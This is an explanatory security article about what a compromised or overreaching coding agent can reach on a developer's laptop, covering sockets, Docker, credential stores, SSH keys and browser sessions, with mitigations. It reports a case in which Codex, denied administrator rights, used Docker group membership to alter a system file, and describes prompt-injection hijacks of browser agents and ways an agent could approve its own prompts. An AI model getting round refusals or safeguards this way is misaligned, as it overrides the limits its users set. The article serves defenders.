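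Apple Events let one Mac application script another, for example to have a mail program send a message. Since 2018, macOS has asked the user for permission the first time one application tries to control another. If a developer grants this permission to a terminal, it usually also covers the agent running there.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events by default. A setting allows them, but Anthropic warns that it "removes code-execution isolation". With the setting on, a sandboxed command can launch other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt, but it still needs the user's consent to script an application that is already running. Claude Code ignores the setting in a project's own files, so a downloaded project can't turn it on.

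On Windows, the program that creates a named pipe decides which accounts may connect to it. COM, a system through which programs use components of other programs, similarly controls which accounts may start or call a component. To avoid becoming a confused deputy, a service can take on its client's identity while it handles a request, so that Windows checks the client's permissions instead of the service's own. This works only if the service's developer uses it in the right places.

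### Local sockets and open ports

Instead of these buses, many background services use a Unix socket, which appears as a file and can have file permissions, or a network port open only to the same computer. A port has no file permissions, so any local program that can connect to it can use the service unless the service requires a password or other authentication.

Development tools depend heavily on these channels, so there is pressure to leave them open. The German software firm makandra wanted its agent to run tests against a local database from inside the sandbox. Its *Claude Code Sandbox* recommends opening all Unix sockets, notes that the sandbox's tools can't limit access to a single socket, and calls the risk acceptable because the tests would not run otherwise.

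The risk depends on what else the machine runs. The session bus is also a Unix socket, so makandra's setting can open that too. On a Linux machine where the developer's account can control the container service, the setting may open a route to administrator rights. Claude Code's Linux sandbox needs an optional filter to block these sockets, so they may already be open if the filter isn't installed. Anthropic describes a similar problem for developers who run Linux inside Windows. Requests to start a Windows program travel over a Unix socket, so a sandboxed command can send them if the filter is missing.

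The sandbox handles local network ports differently on Linux and Mac. On Linux, each sandboxed command gets a private local network and can't connect directly to services on the host. On a Mac, a developer who wants the agent to reach a test server can allow local connections, but this opens every local port. Anthropic cautions that a service without authentication, such as a debugger, could then act for the command outside the sandbox. A browser with its debugging connection open is one such service.

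Agents can also start daemons of their own. The developer Yihua-Liu-1997 objected in *CLI*, a feature request to OpenAI, that Codex's command-line program starts a persistent, self-updating daemon by default, and asked OpenAI to make it optional. The request doesn't describe an attack, but it shows why a list of the daemons on a developer's machine soon goes out of date.

### Why the container service can amount to administrator rights

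A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Docker, the best-known container system, has a background program, called a daemon, that starts and manages containers in response to requests from other programs. Docker warns that this daemon needs administrator rights unless the user opts into rootless mode, and that only trusted users should control it.

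Someone who can give orders to the Docker daemon can have it alter protected parts of the computer, mainly because Docker can share the computer's folders with a container. Developers use this feature every day to let a program in a container work on their project. But the daemon doesn't restrict sharing to the project folder, or to folders that the person asking could normally change.

Docker's daemon checks whether a caller may use its socket and then does what the caller asks. It does this by design, so it isn't strictly a confused deputy. But passing that one check lets a caller do anything from starting a test database to rewriting the operating system's configuration.

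Programs originally reached Docker's daemon through a local network port, and a malicious web page could trick the user's browser into sending requests to the daemon. In version 0.5.2, Docker moved to a Unix socket so that ordinary file permissions could control access. This kept web pages out, but programs run by a developer with permission to use the socket could still reach the daemon.

On Linux, developers usually get that permission by adding their account to a group called "docker", which saves them from typing an administrator password for each command. Docker's installation guide lists this as a separate step and warns, "The docker group grants root-level privileges to the user." Root is the administrator account. An agent running under the developer's account inherits the group membership and those privileges.

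On a Mac, Docker runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so administrator rights in that machine aren't administrator rights on the Mac. The virtual machine can normally access the user's own files, though. An unconfined agent could read those files anyway, but a sandboxed one may be able to use the Docker socket to get around its file restrictions.

### The Codex case of May 2026

At the end of May 2026, a developer reported on X that Codex had changed a protected system file on a Linux computer without administrator rights. The user thunderbong shared the post on Hacker News under the title *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*. Sudo is the usual Linux command for acting as administrator.

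*Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents*, a blog post about the case, reports that Codex was working in the background and needed administrator rights for part of its task. The system refused its ordinary requests for them. Codex then noticed that the user belonged to the docker group and used the container service to replace a live system configuration with a backup copy. When the developer asked how it had done this, Codex explained that the group gave it rights equivalent to an administrator's.

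One commenter on thunderbong's thread recalled using the same technique more than ten years earlier, as a new employee whose manager had forgotten to grant administrator access to a shared server. The commenter had asked the manager first, while Codex, by this account, went ahead on its own after the refusal.

Another commenter pointed out that how serious the behaviour was depends on what the developer had asked for. The developer might have asked Codex to restore a system file from a backup, or Codex might have done it as an unexpected step in fixing something else. The explanation comes from Codex itself, and a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. But it fits how Docker works, and the outcome is the same whatever the reasons were.

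Linux enforced its rules correctly throughout. It blocked the direct requests and allowed a member of the docker group to use Docker. The developer had withheld administrator rights but had also, in effect, granted them through membership in that group. An agent that stopped at the first refusal would never have revealed this mistake, so a setup can seem safe for years with less persistent software.

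Commenters on the thread disagreed about whether to blame Docker or the model. Both criticisms have merit, but they lead to different fixes. Training a model to stop when it is refused access should make such cases rarer, and would help with many other resources. Removing the account's access to the privileged daemon stops every program under that account from using this route.

### Portals and filtered buses

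A portal closes part of the gap by treating the user's choice as the permission. When a program asks to share the screen, the portal shows a window that the program doesn't control, and the program receives only what the user picks there. This is much better than a broad permission granted in advance. But a portal restricts only programs that have no other way to get the same access. An unsandboxed command on X11 can capture the screen without going through the portal. Portals can also remember some approvals, so a developer should check which ones persist.

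Flatpak, a system for packaging Linux applications, applies a similar principle to the session bus. It places a proxy between the bus and a sandboxed application, which by default can reach the portals and little else. A launcher for coding agents could do the same, or withhold the session bus entirely, since a task like fixing a failing test rarely requires the desktop's password store or notification service.

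Whoever sets up the filter has to consider what each permitted service can do, because allowing just one service that starts programs restores much of the access the filter removed.

### Safer access to containers

Many projects need containers for their tests, so an outright ban on them may not last. *How to allow Codex connection to Docker in local environment?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, shows how a developer may react to one. The developer had moved from Claude to Codex, found that Codex's sandbox blocked the local Docker service, and asked how to restore the connection so that the agent could reach things by itself.

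Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work with Docker. Anthropic suggests letting selected Docker commands run outside it, preferably through a narrow rule. But even under a narrow rule, if a permitted command takes its instructions from a configuration file in the project folder, the agent can edit that file and then run the command with the developer's full access.

Putting the agent in a container doesn't confine it if the container can control the host's Docker service. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns that sharing the Docker socket with a sandboxed agent lets it "potentially escape the sandbox", and advises doing so only with fully trusted code. Running a second Docker inside a development container, a popular alternative, has a similar weakness. *Podman, MicroVMs Or The Cloud* (Kaiser, 2026) explains that the standard feature for this needs a privileged container, and that a program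 inside one can take over the host. Developers can turn the feature on with one line of configuration, so it is easy to miss.

In Docker's rootless mode, the daemon runs with the developer's ordinary permissions instead of the administrator's, which limits the access an agent can gain through it. Podman, an alternative to Docker, can start containers without a permanent daemon and is often run rootless too. Either rootless setup would have prevented the change in the Codex case, provided the account had no access to a privileged Docker service.

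*Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents* goes too far in claiming that an attacker inside a rootless container gains "zero leverage" over the host. A rootless service can still share any of the developer's own files with a container. A sandboxed agent that can send commands to the service can therefore act outside its sandbox with the developer's ordinary permissions. Rootless mode also relies on user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives unprivileged programs access to more of the kernel. Ubuntu restricts that feature by default.

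Some commenters on thunderbong's thread recommended a related setting that makes the administrator inside a container an unprivileged user outside it. This helps against an attacker who has broken into one container, but not much against one who controls the Docker daemon, because Docker lets whoever starts a container turn the setting off for that container.

A socket proxy, one of the options Kaiser tested, passes on only approved kinds of request. It therefore acts as a broker, and its safety depends on how closely it checks each request. If it allows "start a container" without checking which folders the container will share, the original problem remains. Docker likewise advises people who let a web server create containers to check every parameter with particular care.

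The cleanest arrangement is to give the agent its own container service. The software blog Arrange Act Assert describes a setup that runs each agent and a private Docker service inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can build and start containers there, but its commands don't reach the host's Docker daemon or containers unless the developer deliberately shares something.

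On a Linux version of the example laptop, the developer could also leave their usual account out of the docker group and enter an administrator password for occasional container work, which is slightly less convenient. If the failing test needs a database container every time, a private service for the agent will be more practical, because the developer would soon turn off the password requirement.

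## Keychains, password stores and signing keys

A credential store encrypts passwords and keys and gives them to programs that need them. macOS, Windows and the main Linux desktops each come with one, and it usually unlocks when the user logs in. On the example laptop, it might hold Wi-Fi passwords, logins saved by command-line tools and the key the browser uses to encrypt cookies.

GNOME's security philosophy for its password store, GNOME Keyring, distinguishes passive attacks from active ones. A passive attacker is outside the user's session and may have stolen the computer, copied its disk or logged in to it as another user. An active attacker can change something inside the session, for example by installing a program. GNOME Keyring is meant to stop passive attacks, but GNOME doesn't promise protection against active ones. A compromised coding agent is already inside the session, so its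 access to stored secrets depends on whether the store also checks which program is requesting them.

### The macOS keychain

macOS does check, but how strictly depends on which of its two keychains holds the item. Apple's *TN3137*, a technical note, describes an older file-based keychain and a newer data protection keychain that came from the iPhone.

In the file-based keychain, each item has an access list. Apple's *Access Control Lists* explains that the list names operations, such as signing with a key, and the applications trusted to carry out each one. A trusted application gets access without a prompt. If another application requests access, macOS asks the user to choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow, and Always Allow adds the application to the list. macOS refuses any operation that the list doesn't mention.

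The data protection keychain uses access groups instead. A program declares its groups in its signed entitlements, and Apple's signing system must authorise them. A program outside an item's group can't get the item, and the user can't grant it access by clicking Always Allow. Only this keychain can require Touch ID for an item or protect a key with the Secure Enclave, Apple's security chip.

Many developer tools don't use it. Apple notes that the authorisation must be inside an app-like package, which command-line tools normally lack. Apple's recommended programming interface also uses the file-based keychain unless the developer specifies otherwise. Access to a login saved by a command-line tool therefore likely depends on an access list and the user's past answers to prompts.

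Both keychains identify the program that makes a request, but that program may be running on behalf of another. If a developer once chose Always Allow for a script interpreter or a general-purpose keychain tool, any command the agent runs through that program gets the same access. A plug-in loaded into a trusted application also gets that application's access. Developers can reduce this risk by removing interpreters and general-purpose tools from the access lists of important items.

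### Windows data protection and Credential Manager

NAI Labs' *Windows Data Protection* (2001) describes the original design of DPAPI, the Windows service that encrypts data for other programs. Windows derives a key from the user's login password and uses it to encrypt a random master key. For each piece of data, it combines the master key with new random data to make a session key, which it never stores. To decrypt the data, a program passes it back to Windows, which derives the session key again, so the program doesn't need the password.

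This works well against someone who has only the disk. But any program running as the same user can decrypt the data if it can find it, which NAI Labs acknowledged as a "small drawback". A program that protects data this way can add its own secret, which Windows then requires for decryption, or have Windows prompt the user and let them set an extra password. Both are optional, and without them the user sees no prompt.

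The program's own secret is a weak obstacle, because the program has to get it from somewhere and another program running under the same account can often get it from the same place. Coding agents are also good at working out how a program handles its data.

Credential Manager stores logins for Windows and its applications. According to Microsoft's *Kinds of Credentials*, user programs can read generic credentials, which applications define for themselves. But only code inside the Local Security Authority, the system process that handles logins, can read the passwords in domain credentials, which give access to an organisation's network. Windows still uses domain credentials to connect the user's programs to network resources automatically, so an agent may be able to use a login whose password it can't read.

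Microsoft doesn't regard access to generic credentials as a flaw. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023), Microsoft Windows engineer Raymond Chen responds to a report that any program running as the user can read that user's saved passwords. He compares the complaint to blaming a bank for letting a hypnotised customer withdraw money after it correctly checked the customer's identity. Chen argues that the security breach has already happened once an attacker can run programs as the user.

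One reader agreed with the person who sent the report, because Android and iOS isolate apps and Windows mostly doesn't. Chen replied that Windows offers similar isolation to apps built for it. Chen is right about what Windows guarantees, but coding agents make the reader's objection more important. It used to be rare for a legitimate program to act on an outsider's instructions, and many developers now run a program all day that takes instructions from text written by strangers.

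Attackers have used this access for years. MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores* lists several malware families that read Credential Manager, and an espionage group, OilRig, that used a tool built to steal credentials from it.

### GNOME Keyring and KDE Wallet

Linux desktops share an interface called the Secret Service, which programs reach over the session bus. According to GNOME's FAQ, any program running with the user's privileges can read secrets in any unlocked keyring in GNOME Keyring, which implements this interface. The main keyring can unlock at login, after which the user isn't normally asked again.

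GNOME openly chose not to hide one program's secrets from another in the same session. In its philosophy, it describes such hiding as "security theater", because the other program could read the first program's memory or watch its windows. The developers said they would welcome stronger protection if Linux desktops first gained application signing, trustworthy prompts and widespread confinement of programs.

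KDE Wallet can prompt the user before it lets a program into a wallet, but a program that is let in can read every password there, according to the KDE handbook as quoted in *KDE Wallet Manager* (Lück, 2013). The check on the program's identity has also been weak. The mailing-list thread *The situation of KWallet, and what to do about it?* includes a complaint that KDE Wallet doesn't restrict programs by default and, when it does, identifies them by name, which malware can imitate. In his reply, Astals Cid (2016) blamed the limits of Linux itself.

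In *KWallet should limit access of applications for security reasons*, Petzel (2021) asked KDE to let each program read only the entries it had created. A commenter replied that desktops would first have to stop programs from impersonating one another. Command-line tools are a further difficulty because the wallet can identify the tool that contacts it but can't tell who ran it, as a contributor explains in the KDE forum thread *KWallet Security Model (Access Control and Isolation)*.

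ArchWiki's *KDE Wallet* recommends turning on the access prompt if the wallet has no password. But myndstream (2022) reported that pip, the standard installer for Python packages, requested access to the wallet while installing a package, and the prompt didn't explain why. Coding agents often install packages, so a developer who sees this request while an agent is working can't easily tell whether it is routine.

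Linux distributions are starting to replace these stores. Fedora approved a newer one, oo7, as the default for desktops that use GNOME Keyring in version 45, released in November 2026. Fedora's *oo7 Secrets Service Provider* (2026) says the aim is to let the store limit a program to particular credentials. In the discussion under Fedora's *F45 Change Proposal* (2026), one of the proposal's owners wrote that GNOME Keyring seemed to be becoming unmaintained, so Fedora would have had to switch eventually.

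Changing the store doesn't by itself separate existing programs from one another. The documentation for oo7 advises sandboxed applications to keep their secrets in their own encrypted file, because the shared service exposes secrets to other applications that can contact it. A coding agent started from an ordinary terminal can contact that service unless something blocks its access to the bus.

### Extraction and use

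An attacker who extracts a key can use it from another computer, even after the developer removes the compromised agent, so the developer has to replace the key everywhere it is accepted. If the attacker can use the key but not extract it, they have to work through the developer's machine and lose access once the agent is gone.

Several strong protections stop attackers from extracting keys but not from using them. In May 2026, Microsoft added VBS key protection to the list of Windows protections it commits to fixing. The feature's stated goal is to prevent even an attacker with administrator rights from exporting a protected key in readable form. That goal doesn't cover an attacker who asks Windows to sign something with the key.

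Using a key can also have lasting effects. If a key lets the agent log in to a server, one login may be enough to add a second key that the attacker controls. If the key signs code, the signatures remain valid after the agent is removed. A developer recovering from a compromise therefore has to check what the agent did with the key, even if nobody could have copied it.

### One SSH key in four places

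Developers use SSH to log in to servers and upload code. The server has a public key, and the developer has the matching private key. At login, the developer's computer uses the private key to sign data specific to that connection, so an attacker can't reuse the signature for another login. How much a compromised agent can do depends on where the private key is stored.

| Where the private key is | Can the agent copy it? | Can the agent get a signature? |
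|---|---|---|
| File without a passphrase | Yes | Yes, on any computer |
| SSH agent, with an encrypted file on disk | Not through the SSH agent | Yes, while the key is loaded |
| Security chip, no touch required | No | Yes, while the chip is available |
| Security chip, touch required | No | Only when someone touches it |

A passphrase encrypts the key file, so a copied file is useless until the attacker guesses or captures the passphrase. However, some developers save the passphrase to avoid typing it. ArchWiki, for example, explains how to keep it in KDE Wallet. An attacker who can read the open wallet can then decrypt the key file.

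An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI, is a background program that holds the decrypted private key and signs on behalf of other programs. It has no function for handing over the key, and OpenSSH's version blocks memory inspection. But any program that can reach the agent's socket can normally request a signature. A developer may be running an SSH agent without having set it up, because GNOME Keyring has included a wrapper for OpenSSH's agent, as a Fedora proposal notes.

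On a laptop with a signing key loaded in an SSH agent, Claude Mythos Preview could have asked the SSH agent for the signature it lacked, without searching another program's memory.

By default, OpenSSH's ssh-agent keeps a key until someone removes it or the program stops. The developer can set a time limit, restrict the servers where the key works, or require confirmation for each use. Confirmation is worthwhile, but it relies on a window on the developer's screen, and on X11 a compromised AI agent may be able to click the confirmation button itself.

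A hardware-bound key stays in a security chip, either in the computer or in a device plugged into it. The chip signs data with the key but doesn't release it. This protection is strongest if the chip created the key, because a key imported from a file may still exist elsewhere. But if the chip signs without requiring any input from the developer, the agent can use the key much as it would use one in an SSH agent. The same is true once the developer has entered a PIN that covers the whole session.

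Requiring a touch for each signature stops a compromised agent from signing on its own, because software can't press a physical button. OpenSSH requires a touch by default for SSH keys that use a FIDO security key, a common type of USB device. A fingerprint reader also checks that the right person is touching it. Neither check shows the person what they are approving, and most security keys have no screen. If the agent makes its request just as the developer is expecting to log in, the developer may approve it by mistake. The agent could also change the code that the developer is about to sign.

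One touch may also authorize more than one action. Some devices can accept further requests for several seconds after a touch, and OpenSSH can reuse an open connection for later commands. Developers who rely on touch should turn off both features for important keys.

### Password managers on the command line

Many password managers have a command-line tool that lets scripts fetch secrets. This keeps passwords out of project files, but the tool is only convenient if it stays unlocked for a while.

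1Password's command-line tool asks for approval the first time a developer uses it in a new terminal window or tab. The approval expires after ten minutes without use, when 1Password locks, or after 12 hours at most. On macOS and Linux, it also covers shells started inside that window or tab, but on Windows those shells need separate approval.

The approval covers a whole 1Password account. If a developer approves the tool to fetch a test database password, an agent working in the same window may also be able to fetch the production database password. An agent can keep the approval from expiring by continuing to use the tool. 1Password checks that the program contacting its app is the genuine command-line tool, but a compromised agent can run that tool. 1Password's guide to its plugins advises users to be mindful of which programs and scripts they run in an approved terminal.

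Some agents are set up to fetch secrets themselves. Nous Research instructs its Hermes agent to use the 1Password tool when a user wants to manage secrets there instead of in plain-text files. With the desktop app, the agent is instructed to keep a terminal session open between commands so that the login remains stable. This setup is better than leaving passwords in files, but it gives the agent access to far more secrets than most tasks require.

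When a user unlocks Bitwarden's command-line tool, it produces a session key that works until the user locks the tool or logs out. Developers usually put this key in an environment variable, which an agent started from the same terminal inherits. The simpler tool pass relies on GnuPG, whose background program by default caches a passphrase for ten minutes after its last use and for two hours at most. During that time, other programs running under the same account can generally use GnuPG to decrypt the stored passwords.

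A developer can reduce the risk by running the agent in a separate window from the password manager's tool. 1Password then shows a new prompt when the agent makes its first request. This protection is weaker if the agent can control other windows. 1Password lists macOS programs with Accessibility permission among its accepted risks, because they may be able to get around the prompt. For an agent that regularly needs secrets, a service account limited to a vault of test credentials is safer than approval for the developer's whole account.

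### Filling in a password without showing it

1Password also offers a broker for browser logins on the Mac. With 1Password for Claude, the agent asks to sign in to a website, the developer approves the request in 1Password's app, and 1Password fills in the password. 1Password says the agent sees the item's title, username and website, but never the password. The approval covers only the chosen items and ends with the agent's session. 1Password fills in an item only on a website saved with that item.

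This protects the password well from a model misled by a web page. It protects less well against a compromised harness, because the design relies on Claude's software to stop reading the page while 1Password fills it in. 1Password accepts that an attacker who can run code under the same account can interfere with its protections. It also relies on the agent's own safeguards to govern what the agent does after login. The broker limits password extraction, and the developer decides which accounts the agent can use by giving or withholding approval.

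### An agent that waits

A compromised agent can get into a store without breaking its encryption by carrying on with its assigned task until the developer unlocks the store for an ordinary reason, such as logging in to something. Short auto-lock timeouts help against an injected instruction that causes only one attempt, but much less against an agent that is still running the next time the developer unlocks the store.

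Asking for a password more often gives only partial protection, because an agent with the developer's permissions may be able to record keystrokes on X11 or show a convincing fake password prompt. Requiring a touch on a security key is better because the touch gives the agent nothing to record and replay, so it has to get a person to approve each use.

A compromised agent can't get past the macOS keychain's access checks just by waiting for the user to unlock the keychain, because unlocking it doesn't change which programs may read an item. The agent can get past them if it can work through a trusted program or if the user approves its request. Waiting doesn't let the agent extract hardware-bound keys either. On Windows and Linux, the default stores do little to stop one ordinary program from reading secrets saved by another program of the same user.

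On all three systems, running the AI agent under a separate account keeps the developer's password store closed to it, as long as the developer doesn't give that account access to the store or the SSH agent. If the developer and the AI agent have to share an account, a sandbox needs to block both the session bus and the SSH agent's socket. Removing the environment variable that holds the socket's location will stop a confused AI agent, but a capable one can search for the socket itself.

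The agent can fix the failing test on the example laptop without access to a password store or a signing key. The developer can then review the fix and upload it from another account, using a key that requires a touch.

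## Browser sessions

After a developer logs in to a website, the browser stores a session token that the website accepts in place of the password. The protections around the stored password don't cover this token. On the example laptop, such tokens give access to the developer's email, the site that hosts the company's code and several administration pages.

### From login to session cookie

A website receives each request separately, so it needs a way to recognise someone who has already logged in. When a developer logs in, the site checks the password and, on many accounts, a second factor such as a code from a phone. It then creates a session and sends the browser a session cookie, a small piece of text that typically contains a long random identifier. The browser saves the cookie and includes it in later requests to that site. The site looks up the identifier and treats each request as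 the developer's.

The cookie is therefore a bearer token. Someone who copies it to another computer can usually continue the session there without a password or a second factor, because the site has already checked both. Helme explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless* that attackers who can do this no longer need to get past the login. Even a security key that requires a touch protects only the login. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind security keys, describes protection for session cookies as a complement to strong login methods.

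Some sites limit the damage by asking for the password again before a change to security settings, and some end a session that suddenly moves to another country. But many cookies last for weeks, and not every site ends existing sessions when the password changes, so after a compromise a developer should also use the site's option to log out on all devices.

A coding agent may run as a separate program on the same computer as the developer's browser, attach to that browser, or use a browser built into the coding tool. Browser makers designed most of their cookie defences to stop other programs on the computer from reading cookies.

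### Encryption tied to the user's login

Chrome encrypts the cookies it saves to disk and relies on the operating system to protect the key. It uses DPAPI on Windows, the keychain on macOS, and GNOME Keyring or KDE Wallet on Linux. Other browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, generally do the same.

Encryption protects the cookies from someone who steals the disk or uses another account on the machine. How well it protects them from a compromised agent depends on the credential store. DPAPI and an unlocked Linux store usually release the key to any of the user's programs, while the macOS keychain checks which program is requesting it. If Chrome on Linux finds no store, it uses a fixed key that provides almost no protection.

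Firefox doesn't encrypt its cookies on disk and relies on file permissions to protect them. macOS blocks programs from accessing Safari's data unless they have Full Disk Access, which an agent can inherit from a terminal.

W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials*, a draft web standard, acknowledges that browsers on common operating systems generally can't protect stored session data from software that has the same privileges as the browser.

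### Application-bound encryption

Google tried to narrow this gap on Windows in July 2024 by introducing application-bound encryption in Chrome 127. A Windows service with system privileges now helps to encrypt the cookie key and records which application the key belongs to. When a program requests the key, the service provides it only if the program is Chrome. Microsoft Edge has this protection too. Chrome doesn't use it on Linux or on macOS, where the keychain already checks the requesting application.

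The service stops an ordinary program from getting Windows to decrypt the cookies. Google said at launch that malware could still succeed if it gained system privileges or inserted its own code into Chrome. Google partly wanted to force attackers into conspicuous actions that security software could catch. Malware makers were advertising ways around the protection within months.

An agent running under the developer's account can't change the service, but it may be able to tamper with the browser that the service trusts. On Windows, it can also usually read cookies from the browser's memory.

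### Restrictions on remote debugging

Chrome has a debugging interface that lets another program control the browser, read pages and retrieve cookies. Web developers use it for automated tests. Encryption on disk doesn't protect cookies from a program connected to this interface, because Chrome has already decrypted them.

After Google introduced application-bound encryption, it saw attackers turn to Chrome's debugging interface. Since Chrome 136, released in spring 2025, desktop versions of Chrome have ignored the launch options that open this interface if the browser is using its standard data folder. This change stops a program from restarting the developer's everyday browser with debugging on. A developer can still debug Chrome with a different data folder, which starts without the usual logins and has its own encryption key.

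It doesn't protect a debugging profile that the developer later logs in to. Other Chromium-based browsers may follow different rules, so a developer who uses one should check its rules.

Google has since added a way to debug the everyday browser while it is running, partly for coding agents that need to examine pages behind a login. In Chrome 144 and later, once a developer turns this on, Chrome asks for approval when a program tries to connect and shows a banner while it is connected. The prompt should stop a background command from connecting unnoticed, but an agent that can control the mouse may be able to approve its own request.

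### Device-bound session credentials

Chrome's newest defence tries to make a copied cookie useless to an attacker. Google took this approach because malware on the machine can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies, so "there is no reliable way to prevent cookie exfiltration using software alone" (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*).

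With device-bound session credentials (DBSC), the site asks the browser at login to create a pair of keys. The private key stays in the computer's security chip, and the site gets the public key. The site issues cookies that expire quickly. According to Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, when a cookie is about to expire, Chrome contacts the site for a new one, and the site can ask for proof that the browser still has the private key. An attacker on another computer can't provide that proof, so a stolen cookie soon stops working.

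A stolen cookie still works until it expires, and an agent that remains on the laptop may be able to copy each replacement. The agent can also use the session through the browser without copying any cookies. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the proposal to release the feature, says that malware will be "forced to act locally", which should make it easier to detect. This helps against criminals who collect cookies from thousands of machines and sell them, but it helps less against a compromised coding agent, which already works locally and sends requests from the developer's own laptop.

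As with an SSH key, brief use of a session can have lasting effects. If a site lets a logged-in user create an access token for scripts, an agent could create one through the browser and send it to another machine. DBSC protects the session's cookies but doesn't bind the new token to the laptop. A site can reduce this risk by requiring a touch on a security key before it creates a token.

The protection also depends on the device being trustworthy at login. Ackerman and colleagues say that some organisations need stronger security when a session begins, and that Google is developing a way to bind new sessions to keys the organisation already trusts. They are also working to extend the protection through single sign-on, in which one login opens many company services.

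DBSC works only where the browser, the computer and the website all support it. Rubery gives Chrome 145 as the first Windows version with the feature, while Ackerman and colleagues give Chrome 146. A gradual release may explain the difference. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, reports a gradual release on Macs from Chrome 147, where DBSC uses Apple's Secure Enclave. Chromium's proposal says that the feature will eventually reach Linux, but as of February 2026 it reported no indication of whether Firefox or Safari would adopt it.

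Google's own accounts have the widest support. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (May 2026) announced that the protection was on by default for business accounts in Chrome on Windows and available for personal ones. Other sites have to add support themselves, mainly by building the parts that register a key and renew a cookie. On the example laptop, the developer's email might therefore have this protection while an old administration page still relies on an ordinary cookie that lasts a month.

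Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no figure. The reduction also concerns theft, so defenders can't use it to estimate how often attackers use a session on the victim's own machine.

### Agents attached to a live browser

Some developers connect an agent directly to the browser they use every day. *Open Sesame*, by aicentral, reports that Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension, which reads the active tab and acts inside logged-in services, has passed seven million downloads. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI released a Chrome extension that gives its coding agent, Codex, access to the browser's live state.

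When a developer lets an agent use their logged-in browser, the browser adds the right cookie whenever the agent opens a page or clicks a button. The agent may be able to read email, merge code or change a server's settings without ever seeing a cookie, so cookie encryption doesn't prevent this. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) don't prevent it either, because the requests come from the right device.

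Giving an agent access to a browser session can be useful. Willison (2025) asked a Claude browser agent to find the Cloudflare setting that controlled access to some of his website's files, and it succeeded. He called the experience very positive, but he watched the agent closely throughout and remained sceptical of browser agents because of prompt injection. Close supervision suits a task that takes a few minutes, but few developers will keep it up through a long coding session.

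Attaching an agent also weakens the separation between websites, which the University of Washington traces to the same-origin policy of 1995. An agent that can read an unsafe site in one tab and a bank account in another can carry information between them. If it follows instructions on the unsafe site, the attacker gets access to the bank account that the policy would have denied the site.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on several browsers with built-in agents. Some of the attacks leaked data from one site to another. The company compares them to two old web attacks, cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs inside a trusted site) and cross-site request forgery (a malicious page makes the browser send requests the user didn't intend). Browser makers and websites spent years building defences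 against both, but those defences restrict web pages, whereas an agent acts with the user's authority.

OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that the security company Zenity Labs hijacked browser agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, in some cases without a click from the user. Such demonstrations show that the products had exploitable flaws, but not how often an attack would succeed against an ordinary user.

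Other extensions in the same browser are also a risk. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that researchers had used a single extension to hijack the AI features of five products, including Claude's. Some demonstrations reached files, sensors and browser data. Google and Microsoft had fixed the flaw in Chrome and Edge by September 22, according to 窓の杜's *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026). A developer who attaches an agent to a browser should remove extensions they don't need, including those unrelated to AI.

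Someone who reviews only the list of installed browser extensions can miss a connection between the browser and the desktop. That Privacy Guy reports in *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* that Claude Desktop registered a connection in Brave for an extension the author had never installed, and calls this a back door. Such a registration lets a named extension start and talk to a program on the computer, so it should do nothing without the extension. But it prepares a channel between the browser and the desktop that the user didn't ask for.

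Some tools ask the user to approve each website before the agent acts there. If the harness enforces these approvals, they have the same weakness as Claude Code's list of approved desktop applications.

### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview the web page it is building or read documentation. OpenAI shut down Atlas, its standalone browser, in August 2026 and moved browsing into the ChatGPT desktop application, where Codex can use it. A built-in browser usually keeps its own cookies, so it starts without the developer's logins. The risk is that the browser is part of a program with access to the developer's files and the agent.

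On October 29, 2026, Forever Security disclosed flaws in the built-in browsers of five coding tools, a pattern it called EMBRACE. The researcher Gal Weizman wrote the disclosure. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, explains that ordinary browsers treat every page as hostile. They stop a page from running commands on the computer, stop a local file from reading the user's other files, and keep control of the address bar. The toolmakers had loosened their browsers' restrictions to make them more useful to an agent, and one of these protections failed in each product.

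The table gives the position on October 30, as reported by Zorz and by KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026).

| Tool | What the flaw allowed | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | A local page could read files across the disk | No fix; OpenAI told The Register that it was working on one |
| VS Code | The same | No fix; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | The same | Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted a similar one; no public word on a fix |
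| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run a command, after one key press by the developer | Fixed on October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false address | Fixed on October 13, before Forever reported it |

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one click on a page in a malicious project let the page collect SSH keys and access tokens from the researchers' test machine and send them away. A compromised agent with an unrestricted shell could already read those files, so the flaw gives it little extra access. The flaw matters more when the agent isn't compromised or when a sandbox confines its commands, because the page's own code reads the files. A sandbox around the agent's shell doesn't necessarily cover the harness's browser.

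Anthropic and Microsoft both cited Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks whether the developer trusts a project folder, as their reason for declining. Weizman replied that the prompt gives "zero protection" because a coding tool is unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it. A trusted project can often run code anyway, which supports the makers' position, but a developer who wants to read an unfamiliar project's report has no reason to expect that opening the page will expose the whole disk. Anthropic turned down the report that Forever filed on July 23 but accepted an equivalent one that Noma Security filed the next day.

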